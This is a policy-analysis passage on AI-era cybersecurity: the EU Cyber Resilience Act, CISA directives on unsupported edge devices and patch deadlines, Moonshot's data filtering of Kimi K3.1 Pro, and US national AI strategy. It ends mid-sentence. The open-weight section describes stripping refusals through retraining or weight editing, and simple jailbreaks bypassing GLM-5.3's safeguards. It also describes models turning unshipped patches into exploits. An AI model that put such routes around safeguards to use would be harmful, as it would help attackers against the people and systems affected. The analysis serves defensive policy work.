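These are sensible goals, and most resemble what the EU is making compulsory. But each company chose its own measures and reported its own progress, with no penalty for failure. One might count logins while another counts the flaws it has removed, so nobody can add the results together or tell how much the companies would have done anyway.

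The US federal government also tried to use its buying power. Rules from 2022 required its software suppliers to attest that they followed secure development practices, but this self-reporting was weak evidence of security. The White House budget office withdrew the requirement in January 2026, as described in the section on memory-safe languages.

Letting customers sue software companies over insecure products would be a bigger change. The Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy asked Congress to make companies liable for such products and to shield those that followed recognized security practices. Congress passed no such law during Biden's term. Supporters argue that companies will prevent more flaws if they have to pay for the damage. The main difficulty is deciding how much care is enough, since even the best software has flaws. Cheap AI scans could make that decision easier,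 because a court could ask whether the company had run one and what it did with the results.

The UK chose a narrow mandate. Since April 29, 2024, makers of internet-connected consumer devices may not ship them with a universal default password. They must also publish where people can report flaws and how long the device will get security updates. Fines can reach £10 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

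An inspector can check compliance with all three British rules using little more than the device and the company's website, so the rules are easy to enforce. They do much less to address flaws in the code. The UK sets no minimum support period, so a manufacturer can comply by promising a single year of updates. Publishing the period helps buyers who compare products, but few people choose a router by how long it will receive updates. The EU's five-year minimum also protects buyers who don't check.

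### Is the Act worth its cost?

The Commission's 2022 impact assessment estimated that compliance would cost up to €29 billion, about 2 percent of the €1,485 billion annual turnover of the market the Act covers. It also estimated that fewer security incidents would save companies €180 to €290 billion a year. Even if manufacturers had to pay the full €29 billion every year, the Act would break even by delivering 10 to 16 percent of the estimated savings.

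That leaves a wide margin for error, which matters because the estimate is rough. The projected savings equal 3 to 5 percent of the Commission's figure for the yearly worldwide cost of cybercrime, €5.5 trillion, and such totals are little better than guesses. The assessment also predates AI models that can find hundreds of flaws in a product. These models make compliance more expensive, because manufacturers have more flaws to fix, but they also increase the damage that unpatched products can do.

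Small firms may struggle most. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites an open-source industry survey in which 66 percent of software producers were unfamiliar with the Act, a larger share than the year before. The Commission's guidance includes 67 worked examples, national response teams have to run help desks, and small firms face no fine for missing the 24-hour deadline. None of this pays for five years of patches, which is likely to be a small manufacturer's largest new expense. Some may leave the market, and the law is partly intended to remove products that their makers could never have afforded to maintain.

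Others fear that companies will produce paperwork instead of making their products more secure. CircleID's *Unfolding Forensics of a Lawfare Train Wreck* argues that the Act's duties are so broad that they make it less effective and hard to enforce. This is a fair criticism of the requirement for an "appropriate" level of security, which a company can answer with extensive documentation. It applies less to automatic updates and the support period, because a router's owner can see whether the manufacturer has kept its promise.

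A badly written rule could discourage patching if it required manufacturers to repeat their compliance checks after each fix. According to the Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026), the final guidance reduces this risk for routine security fixes. The Coalition represents the industry and had lobbied for the change, but defenders also benefit from it.

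### A government store of unpatched flaws

The reporting duty drew some of the strongest objections. In October 2023, dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that it would give many government agencies details of flaws that had no patch yet. Intelligence services could use those details for spying, and an attacker who broke into the database would have a list of flaws to exploit.

The final text limits this danger. Manufacturers must report a flaw only when there is reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited it, so the thousands of unexploited flaws that AI models find stay out of the database unless someone reports them voluntarily. China's two-day reporting rule, by contrast, also covers unexploited flaws. The EU's early reports need only general information about a flaw, not a working exploit. In exceptional cases, the response team that first receives a report can delay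 sharing it with other countries.

Some risk remains, because a capable AI model can use even a general description to narrow its search for the flaw. But at least one attacker already knows about the flaw by the time a report is due, and secrecy leaves other victims unaware of it. A 24-hour warning seems worth the risk if the response teams use it to protect people rather than just file it.

ENISA's reporting platform came online at the last moment. It was still not live on June 29, according to *ENISA's Single Reporting Platform Was Still Not Live* (cyberresilienceact.eu, 2026), but was running by September 14, according to *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026). The security company AISLE (2026) used AI to review the platform's code for flaws before the first reporting deadline and will keep checking it.

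It may take a while to learn whether the reports help. ENISA must deliver its first analysis of trends in them by September 2028. The Commission's review of the platform, due the same month, must examine whether delays by national teams kept warnings from reaching other countries in time.

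## Retiring exposed devices: CISA's directive on unsupported edge equipment

On February 5, 2026, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-02, which orders US federal civilian agencies to find and remove edge devices that their manufacturers no longer support. According to CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a device is unsupported once its manufacturer no longer monitors it for flaws or supplies patches. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, lets owners keep a router after its updates stop.

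### Why attackers like edge devices

Routers, firewalls and VPN gateways (the machines that let staff connect from home) have to accept traffic from the internet, so an attacker anywhere can send them data. An attacker who breaks into one can get far into the network. These devices connect to many other systems, often including the one that checks employees' logins, according to CISA's explanation of the directive in Intelligence Community News' *CISA releases directive on edge device risk mitigation*.

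The break-in may also go unnoticed. Eclypsium, which sells security for network equipment, points out that the monitoring software organizations put on their laptops and servers often doesn't cover that equipment. Pat Opet, head of security at JPMorganChase, blames the old architecture of these devices, which customers can't inspect. He said half the critical flaws the bank dealt with in the past year were in equipment at the edge of its network.

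Once a manufacturer stops supporting a device, every remaining flaw stays open for as long as the device is in use. Patches for a newer model may even help attackers, because they can reveal flaws in code it shares with the old one.

Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. Eclypsium reports that VPNs, firewalls, routers and switches were involved in 5 percent of them, up from 1.5 percent the year before. The incidents took place between November 2024 and October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), so they predate the strongest AI models.

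The threefold rise is probably misleading, because Verizon also changed how it classifies attacks through remote-access equipment. In Verizon's 2025 report, 20 percent of breaches involved an exploited flaw, and 22 percent of the exploited flaws were in VPNs and edge devices, according to DomainTools. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of 4.4 percent of breaches, not far below the new figure.

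Five percent of breaches is more than 1,100 cases in a single year's data. That figure includes breaches involving supported devices, so the share that CISA's order could prevent is smaller.

### What agencies have to do, and by when

The directive gives agencies two years to complete five steps:

| Deadline | What agencies must do |
|---|---|
| At once | Update edge devices that run outdated software to a supported version, unless this would disrupt a critical function |
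| May 5, 2026 | Tell CISA which devices on its list of unsupported models they use |
| February 5, 2027 | Remove listed devices whose support has ended by then, and report all other edge devices that are unsupported or will be within a year |
| August 5, 2027 | Remove all remaining unsupported edge devices |
| February 5, 2028 | Have a permanent process for finding edge devices and removing them before their support ends |

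The last step matters most in the long run because, without it, agencies would remove their old equipment once and then let its replacements age in the same way.

The directive also covers equipment that contractors manage and services they host for an agency. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an industry-backed group, lists the main exceptions. The directive exempts cloud services that agencies buy through FedRAMP, the government's approval program for such services, and operational technology, the equipment that controls physical systems such as pumps and heating. It also exempts national security systems and certain military and intelligence systems.

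CISA gave agencies a year for the first removals so that they could pay for replacements, according to CyberScoop's *CISA tells agencies to stop using unsupported edge devices*. CISA issued the order in February in response to hacking campaigns by foreign states, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the schedule looks slower now than it did then. An agency that follows the schedule exactly may still have an unsupported firewall facing the internet in the summer of 2027.

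### Removing flaws that nobody has found

In the f × p × d formula, an unsupported device has a patching rate (p) close to zero, so a better AI model helps defenders very little. The model can find the device's flaws, but nobody will fix them, and attackers can still exploit whatever their own models find.

Suppose an old firewall contains 20 flaws, and attackers have a 2 percent chance of finding and using each one within a year. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one flaw lets them in is

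1 − (1 − 0.02)²⁰ = 33%

If AI raises the chance for each flaw to 10 percent, the probability rises to 88 percent. In both cases, an agency can reduce the probability to zero by unplugging the firewall, if it doesn't need another one. It doesn't have to know what the flaws are or find them first.

Most agencies will have to buy a replacement, though, which will have its own flaws. If the new firewall also has 20 flaws, and updates fix half before attackers can use them, the probability at the higher attack rate is 65 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why replacing a device helps much less than doing without it. An agency should first ask whether it still needs the device.

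A cheaper measure is to hide part of the device from the internet. CISA's 2023 directive on exposed management interfaces, BOD 23-02, took this approach to the pages that administrators use to change a device's settings. When an agency learns that such a page is reachable from the internet, it has 14 days to remove it from the internet or put a separate access check in front of it. Outsiders can then no longer reach flaws in the page, including undiscovered ones. But a VPN gateway must still accept login attempts from the internet, so flaws in the software that handles them remain exposed.

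Attackers have found many flaws to exploit in new equipment. According to TrendAI, state-sponsored hackers exploited critical flaws in products from most of the major edge-device vendors between 2024 and 2026. In September 2025, CISA issued an emergency order that gave agencies only days to disconnect unsupported Cisco firewalls and update the rest. The next month, it issued another for F5 equipment, including products that were still supported, according to a FedRAMP (2025) notice to cloud providers.

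The directive's timing is also slightly unlucky, because agencies must finish replacing their old devices by August 2027, four months before the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act begin. Some will therefore buy equipment designed before any law required secure default settings, and may keep it for years.

### Three days to install a patch

Vendor support helps only if owners install the updates. Owners fully patched barely half of the flaws that attackers exploited in VPNs and similar equipment in 2024, and patching took a median of 32 days, according to SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR Flags Major Patch Delays on VPNs, Edge Appliances*.

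CISA has tried to speed up patching since 2021, when its directive BOD 22-01 created a catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities. Agencies had to fix every flaw in the catalog, usually within two or three weeks. Organizations in general are much slower. In 2025, they fully fixed only 26 percent of the catalog's flaws, down from 38 percent a year earlier, and the median time for a full repair rose from 32 to 43 days. One reason is that the typical organization had 50 percent more of these flaws to fix. These figures, which Eclypsium takes from Verizon's report, mostly describe organizations that CISA can't give orders to, so they show how slow patching is without a mandate but don't measure how much a mandate speeds it up.

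On June 10, 2026, CISA replaced the old deadlines with a stricter and more selective system. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) makes the urgency of a repair depend on four questions:

- Can people reach the device from the internet?
- Is the flaw in the catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can an attacker automate the whole attack?
- Does a successful attack give partial or total control of the device?

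If the first three answers are yes and the attacker would gain total control, the agency has three days to patch the flaw. It also has to check whether anyone has already broken in, because a patch doesn't remove an intruder. Lower-risk flaws can wait. Agencies used to rely more on general severity scores (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*), but those scores don't reflect whether attackers can reach the flaw on a particular agency's network.

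CISA cited AI as a reason for the change because AI may shorten the time between a patch and the first attack. AI is also adding so many flaws to the queue that it makes sense to let agencies postpone minor repairs. Edge devices will often fall into the most urgent group because they meet the first condition by definition.

Agencies have until December 7, 2026, to adopt the new deadlines, but CISA was already setting shorter ones for particular flaws. On Tuesday, October 27, DiMolfetta (2026) reported an order about PHP, a programming language used by many websites, in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*.

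The law firm Wiley Rein considers the new timelines close to unrealistic. Its alert, *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), points out that the directive assumes a patch exists and doesn't cover flaws that attackers exploit before CISA adds them to the catalog. An agency may also struggle to determine whether an attack can be automated. A longer deadline wouldn't solve these difficulties, and even three days is too long when an exploit follows a patch within hours.

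### Do agencies follow the orders?

The first big test of the edge-device order was the inventory that agencies had to deliver by May 5. No public figures appear to exist on how many did. Outsiders can't check either, because CISA keeps its list of unsupported models private. The first deadline for removing devices is February 5, 2027.

Federal law requires agencies to comply with CISA's directives, but CISA can't fine them. CISA tracks the deadlines with the White House budget office, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*. When the order came out, CISA's Nick Andersen did not name a way to force a reluctant agency to act, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Agencies usually try to follow such orders anyway, according to CyberScoop.

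Agencies have not always complied with CISA's directives. One from December 2024 required them to apply a set of secure settings to their cloud software by June 2025. Starks (2026) reported in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* that 88 of 102 agencies had not applied all of them. In February 2026, 78 still hadn't. The inspector general who counted them blamed CISA's lack of power to enforce its orders.

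That count is harsh, since an agency that applied every setting but one still failed. However, the missing settings included some basic ones, such as multi-factor authentication.

Agencies have also struggled to inventory their connected devices and operational technology. The White House budget office wanted the first inventories by September 2024. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the progress of 22 agencies. Two years after the deadline, 15 had an inventory and only seven had met all the requirements, according to GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026). Agencies cited technical problems, a lack of resources and competing priorities.

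The first stage of the edge-device order is easier, because agencies only have to look for the models on CISA's list. Finding every unsupported device by February 2027 is closer to the task that most agencies failed. It is also essential, since an agency can't remove a router it has forgotten about. For the orders to work as written, CISA probably needs to publish each agency's progress, or the budget office needs to tie some of an agency's funding to it.

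### Small operators outside CISA's reach

CISA can't order a city, a hospital or a private water company to replace equipment, but together with the FBI and Britain's NCSC, it urges them to follow the directive voluntarily. Their joint fact sheet recommends keeping an inventory of devices with the date support ends for each, replacing old models promptly, and turning on automatic updates. It also points readers to nonbinding Australian government guidance on old equipment and edge devices.

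Keeping the list of unsupported models private makes the advice harder to follow. CISA may want to avoid giving attackers a list of easy targets, but attackers, like owners, can already look up when a manufacturer ended support. Publishing the list would save a small utility more time than it would save a well-funded intelligence service.

Replacement is expensive even for federal agencies, which have to find most of the money themselves. A small operator may have neither the budget nor the staff for it. CISA is also offering less help. In September 2026 it was ending six free security assessments for critical infrastructure operators because of its workload, according to *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators* (Geller, 2026).

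Attacks on American water systems in July 2026 increased the pressure for wider rules. In October, a coalition urged CISA to issue a directive on the operational technology that federal agencies use, which the edge-device directive exempts (Starks, 2026, in *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT*). The new directive would cover federal buildings, laboratories and hospitals, but not the local utilities that the hackers attacked.

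It would also need different rules. The July attackers changed passwords to disconnect the controllers that run the equipment, and GAO's account doesn't mention an unpatched flaw. A new controller with an exposed login page could be attacked the same way. Industrial equipment is also hard to replace without interrupting service, so a rule that gets it off the open internet would protect more people sooner than one that requires new hardware.

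Government contracts can extend some duties without a new law. FedRAMP is requiring its cloud providers to adopt patching rules that match CISA's by December 7, 2026 (FedRAMP, 2026). This works for companies that want to sell to the government, but a town's water company sells only to the town. Extending the duty to it would require legislation or action by a sector regulator, and probably a grant to pay for the new equipment.

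## Limiting the offensive skill of open-weight models: the case of Kimi K3.1 Pro

A patching deadline or an early-access program protects people only until attackers get a capable model that nobody supervises, such as an open-weight model. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot tried to make its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous by removing cyberattack material from its training before publishing the weights.

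### Why published weights are different

A company that runs its own model can monitor requests, block some of them, ban a user or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that all of these measures depend on controlling access. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't take them back.

A developer can still train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but refusals don't stop much misuse. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested refusals in GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit without any stated bad intent. Anyone with the weights can also remove the refusals altogether with a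 little extra training or by editing the model directly.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was no harder to misuse. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, but CAISI's results are consistent with theirs.

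Filtering the training data is meant to leave the model without the skill in the first place, so there is no refusal to remove.

### What Moonshot filtered out

Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by giving Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model it released in July, much more training. It noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as the extra training increased. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company traced this improvement to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in the reinforcement learning that followed, in which a model is rewarded for completing tasks. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

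Moonshot then measured the effect on an internal benchmark of exploit development. The tasks use recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, with the usual protections switched on. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. To pass, it has to run code of its choice on the target within three attempts. The scores come from Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*:

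| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the filtering | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Without filtering, the new model would have scored 57.2 points higher than its predecessor. Filtering reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The two models were released 99 days apart, so if the skill grew steadily, filtering removed about 16 days of progress.

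That may be too harsh, because scores near 100 percent have little room to differ. The share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5 to 19 percent. CAISI compares models by their odds of solving a task, which gives more weight to differences between high scores. On that scale, filtering removed about 27 percent of the gain, or nearly four weeks' worth. By either measure, filtering removed far less skill than three months of further training had added. An attacker can also run the model more than three times.

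The table also shows that the filtering lowered the best open-model score on this test by only about five points, from 90.5 to 85.7, because DeepSeek's open model already scored higher than the filtered K3.1 Pro.

An 81 percent score doesn't mean that K3.1 Pro can break into four out of five well-defended systems, though. Moonshot's tasks are evidently easier than those in a test by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), which used 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3 ran its own code in a third of Moonshot's tasks but never in the Chrome test, where the best closed models succeeded on about 20 flaws.

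### Would the skill come back?

The best-known evidence that the effects of data filtering can withstand retraining comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about biological threats from the training data of small language models. The models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such text, far more than models protected by other methods. But they could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt.

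Cyber skill is probably harder to keep out of a model than the ability to help build biological weapons. Much of that ability is specific knowledge, which a developer can delete. Writing an exploit depends heavily on understanding code, which is the skill Moonshot's customers are paying for. K3.1 Pro solved 81 percent of the tasks even though Moonshot had removed the security material from its extra training. Moonshot also built the model from Kimi K3 rather than from scratch, so it kept whatever K3 had already learned about security.

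GLM-5.3 is another sign that general training also improves cyber skill. It uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai credits all its gains to later training, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. Z.ai calls the resulting cyber capabilities "emergent". CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4 percent on ExploitBench, the test built on Chrome's engine. Two months after GLM-5.2's release, Z.ai reported 54.4 percent for GLM-5.3, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Z.ai may have included security exercises in GLM-5.3's later training, so this is weaker evidence than Moonshot's direct comparison.

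Somebody could also train the model on the material that was filtered out. A developer would build such exercises from disclosed flaws and their patches, which are public. Retraining a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters takes a lot of expensive chips, which rules out most criminals but not a foreign intelligence service. However, only one group would have to do the work and post the result online for others to use it.

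No one appears to have published a test of how much retraining K3.1 Pro would need to recover its lost 9.5 points. Anyone with the weights and enough chips could now run one, and the result would be more informative about filtering than the original scores are.

### How much of a head start is there to protect?

Restrictions on open models can only preserve or extend the lead that closed models already have. Three groups have estimated that lead for cyber skills. Epoch AI's estimate appears in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) and in *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), which also gives the scores behind it.

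| Tester and method | Open model | Closed models at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, individual tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, several tests combined | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Barry, index of cyber tests | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Between GPT-5.4 (March) and GPT-5.5 (April) | 6 to 7 months |

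These figures are closer than they look because AISI measures the time between the two releases, while Epoch AI counts back from October, when GLM-5.3 was already two months old. Epoch's gap would be four to five months if measured AISI's way. Some of the index scores are also based on only a few tests.

The lead of closed models over open-weight models has shrunk. AISI had put it at 6 to 10 months, based on internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. The lead in general ability may now be even shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on December 3.

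An average lag can hide a large difference in skill when the leading models suddenly improve. In July, GLM-5.2 was four months behind by CAISI's measure, but it scored 21.4 percent on ExploitBench against 57.2 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and 39.3 percent against 65.6 percent on a set of difficult hacking puzzles. GLM-5.3 closed most of the ExploitBench gap in August, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The comparison is approximate because Z.ai and CAISI may have run the test differently. Defenders with Anthropic's newer Mythos 5, which scored 78 percent, were still ahead.

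Open models are further behind at carrying out a whole attack. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and that the model completed three at least once. That was still Irregular's best result for an open model. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of an attack on one of AISI's simulated company networks in one of ten tries, but no defenders were monitoring that network.

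For some parts of the work, there may be no head start. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the security company AISLE found that small open models could reproduce some of the model's headline discoveries when given the relevant pieces of code. Spotting a mistake in a short function is much easier than finding the right function among millions of lines, and a model that flags the faulty code may also flag a lot of sound code. The result suggests that an attacker who already knows roughly where to look doesn't need a frontier model, but it doesn't show that a small model could have made the discoveries on its own.

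### Other ways to slow the spread

Moonshot says it aims to avoid publishing weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and reports that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This rule delays the open release of a given capability but sets no fixed limit, because the permitted level rises as closed models improve. An attacker can also use a slightly weaker open model for tasks that the closed models' safeguards would block.

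Testing a model before release costs little compared with training it. AISI and CAISI published their results for Kimi K3 on July 23, a week after Moonshot launched it as an online service and four days before the company's deadline for publishing the weights. They found that its safeguards had not prevented it from attempting offensive work, but neither agency could stop the release. A test is more useful if someone has agreed in advance what a bad result would change. Testing should also cover versions with refusals removed and versions with extra training on exploits, since attackers can make both. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its built-in refusals in place, so the results show only the minimum that a determined user could get from the model.

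Staged release gives defenders time with the model before everyone else gets the weights. Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai also published a ledger of 2,436 flaws it had found in 269 open-source projects. But GLM-5.3's weights were public by the end of September, less than seven weeks after the announcement. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights 12 days after offering the model as a service.

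Both periods are shorter than the usual 90 days for coordinated disclosure. A developer could instead use its new model to look for vulnerabilities in widely used software, send the maintainers tested patches, and publish the weights once users have had time to install them. This would probably help defenders more than a 9.5-point cut in a test score. But the delay would hurt the developer commercially. Moonshot replaced Kimi K3 after 99 days, so a model held back for 90 days would be nearly out of date when its weights came out.

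A licensing rule could make such a delay compulsory for models that score above some threshold. China's proposal is narrower. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), draft export controls from October would ban the export of AI technology that generates malware and restrict tools that help find vulnerabilities. For open weights, the ban on dedicated malware tools matters less than how such rules would treat a general-purpose model with strong cyber skills. Rules are also harder to enforce on open-weight models than on closed ones. When the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June, Anthropic could switch off access, but nobody can switch off weights that other people have already downloaded.

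Governments can also try to slow the developers down, for example by curbing distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at exploits than at other work. If so, blocking exploit requests on closed models has a second benefit, because it leaves imitators with fewer examples to copy.

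Restricting chips could have a larger effect. Moonshot found that exploit skill rose as it scaled up the later stages of training, which requires more computing power. But chip limits slow progress in all of a model's skills, including the coding skill that defenders need. Some companies also get around the limits. In July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips.

### The case against restrictions

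Some defenders can't send their data to an outside company. A hospital investigating a break-in, for example, may have patient records on the affected machines. Defenders can run an open model inside their own network and adapt it to unusual equipment, and no supplier can change or withdraw it halfway through an investigation. Hugging Face used open models in its defense after its staff ran into refusals from frontier models while responding to a break-in.

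Open models are also cheaper. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Moonshot argues that open models help more organizations check old software that rarely gets a security review. Criminals get the same low prices, but they can also steal an account or jailbreak a closed model, while a small defender who doesn't qualify for a restricted program has few other options.

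Others think the danger was exaggerated. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, argued in the autumn that an open-weight Mythos in April would have been more or less fine. GLM-5.3 had reached that level, its weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little evidence that much had changed. A wave of critical flaws in October, including some in PHP and GitLab, led him to re-examine that view. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by it but admits he is nervous about it. He argues that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack and that the industry can patch its way through a difficult period.

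No catastrophe followed, as he says, but GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had spent about five months repairing software with Mythos Preview and similar models. The absence of a catastrophe in September therefore doesn't show that the same release would have been harmless in April, and it may even be evidence that the head start worked. A month or two is also a short time to judge by, and AI-driven attacks have risen since September, though the NCSC hasn't linked the rise to open models in particular.

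Open-weight models can already write working exploits for Firefox. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Mozilla had published in its source code but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working exploits for six Firefox releases at about $1,000 each. One let a malicious website take files from a visitor's computer. Limiting open models won't fix this, because GLM-5.3 is already out. Mozilla could shorten the gap by shipping fixes sooner after they appear in the code.

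The hardest objection to answer is that one country's limit wouldn't bind developers in others. By Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, almost twice as far as K3.1 Pro. If the United States banned the release of capable open weights, attackers would keep using the better Chinese models, and American defenders who need a private model would have to use them too. A Chinese rule would cover the leading open developers, but it could also push their customers toward models from countries without one. To delay attackers, a limit would have to bind Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek as well as the American companies that might take their place.

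## National strategies: the 2025 US AI Action Plan and what followed

Only a government can make a limit on open-weight models binding, but in 2025 the US government chose to encourage such models. The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that July, about nine months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The White House expected AI to strengthen both attackers and defenders, and argued that operators of critical infrastructure could stay ahead of attackers by adopting AI tools. It acknowledged that many operators have little money, but none of the plan's cyber recommendations would pay for the tools.

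### What agencies delivered

The plan makes 103 recommendations on all parts of AI policy. By August 27, 2026, agencies had completed seven and partly carried out 54, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). Another nine were in progress, and the status of the other 33 was unclear from the public record. A recommendation counted as completed if an agency had published something, such as guidance, whether or not the guidance had worked.

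The cyber measures had mixed results:

| Measure | Who leads it | State by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information-sharing center for AI threats | Department of Homeland Security (DHS) | Under discussion in February 2026, with no sign of a launch since |
| Guidance on AI flaws and incidents | DHS, CISA and the standards institute NIST | Little public evidence of new guidance |
| Secure-by-design AI | Defense Department and intelligence agencies | A NIST draft on the security of AI data centers |
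| Evaluation of frontier models | CAISI | Several published evaluations |
| Support for open models | Commerce Department and National Science Foundation | Computing power for researchers, but no federal market for it |

Neither the Wilson Center's review nor GovCIO Media's *One Year Later*, a list of programs that grew out of the plan, gives a budget for any of the five.

The plan called for a new information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) devoted to AI. ISACs let companies in one industry warn each other about threats. In February 2026, a CISA official could point only to an "ongoing policy dialogue" and had no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). IT-ISAC, the technology industry's center, had argued against creating one from scratch in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. The objection is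 reasonable, since a hospital that already gets warnings from a health-sector center gains little from a second source.

The plan's guidance and secure-by-design measures mostly concern attacks on AI systems, such as data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from. By mid-2026, the more urgent problem was AI finding flaws in ordinary software, so carrying out these measures in full would have helped less than a reader might expect from their headings. CISA (2025) released a voluntary playbook for sharing information about AI threats six months before the plan, and the Wilson Center's review mentions no newer version.

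Model evaluation has progressed furthest. CAISI has published tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, as well as a joint test of Kimi K3 with Britain's AISI. The Wilson Center found no public record of how agencies use the results when they buy software or protect infrastructure.

For open models, a national program has given computing power and other resources to more than 600 research teams. By mid-July 2026, however, security worries had reportedly led the administration to consider banning Chinese open models, according to Aspen Digital. A ban would also hurt American defenders who run these models on their own machines.

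### A smaller CISA

DHS and CISA received much of this work while CISA was losing a third of its staff. CISA started with 3,292 employees, and the administration proposed cutting that to 2,324 for fiscal 2026, according to Defense One (2025). MeriTalk reported 2,389 employees in January 2026. Daily Security Review's *CISA Faces $700M More Cuts as Mullin Signals Restructure* puts the number at about 2,200 by June, fewer than the administration had proposed.

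CISA's funding was also unsettled. A January 2026 bill proposed $2.6 billion for the year, about $300 million less than before, with $20 million set aside for critical hires, according to Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026). A dispute over immigration enforcement then held up DHS's full-year funding and led to a shutdown. According to Defense One (2026), CISA's acting director had warned that the agency would be unable to scan proactively for vulnerabilities during a shutdown.

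The 2027 budget request would eliminate 867 positions at CISA and leave 2,865, according to Cybersecurity Dive. CISA employed over 600 fewer people than that in June, so many of the positions must be empty. The funding cut is more serious, and reports put it at either $386 million or more than $700 million, probably because they start from different baselines. The request would also reduce the number of security advisers around the country and sharply reduce training support for infrastructure operators, the people who most need help with AI tools.

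CISA has also lost influence. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cyber coordinator, told Axios that the agency lacked "the bench strength" to help shape AI policy (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026). It was missing from public discussion of the White House's new AI task force in the autumn. Experts warned that without CISA the task force could have trouble working with infrastructure operators (Geller, *As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026).

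### The March strategy and the June order

On March 6, 2026, the White House published a seven-page national cyber strategy. The administration promised companies new incentives to identify and disrupt hostile networks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Strategy Zeroes in on Offensive Cyber, AI Race* (2026). It also committed to securing AI, from data centers to models, and to using AI agents that detect and disrupt foreign threats on their own, according to Mayer Brown (2026). Each of the strategy's six pillars resembles earlier policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026). EDUCAUSE's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy* notes that the administration offered no detailed plan for how a weakened CISA would carry out its role.

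Mythos Preview arrived a month later and forced a more specific response. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which had four main parts for cyber defense:

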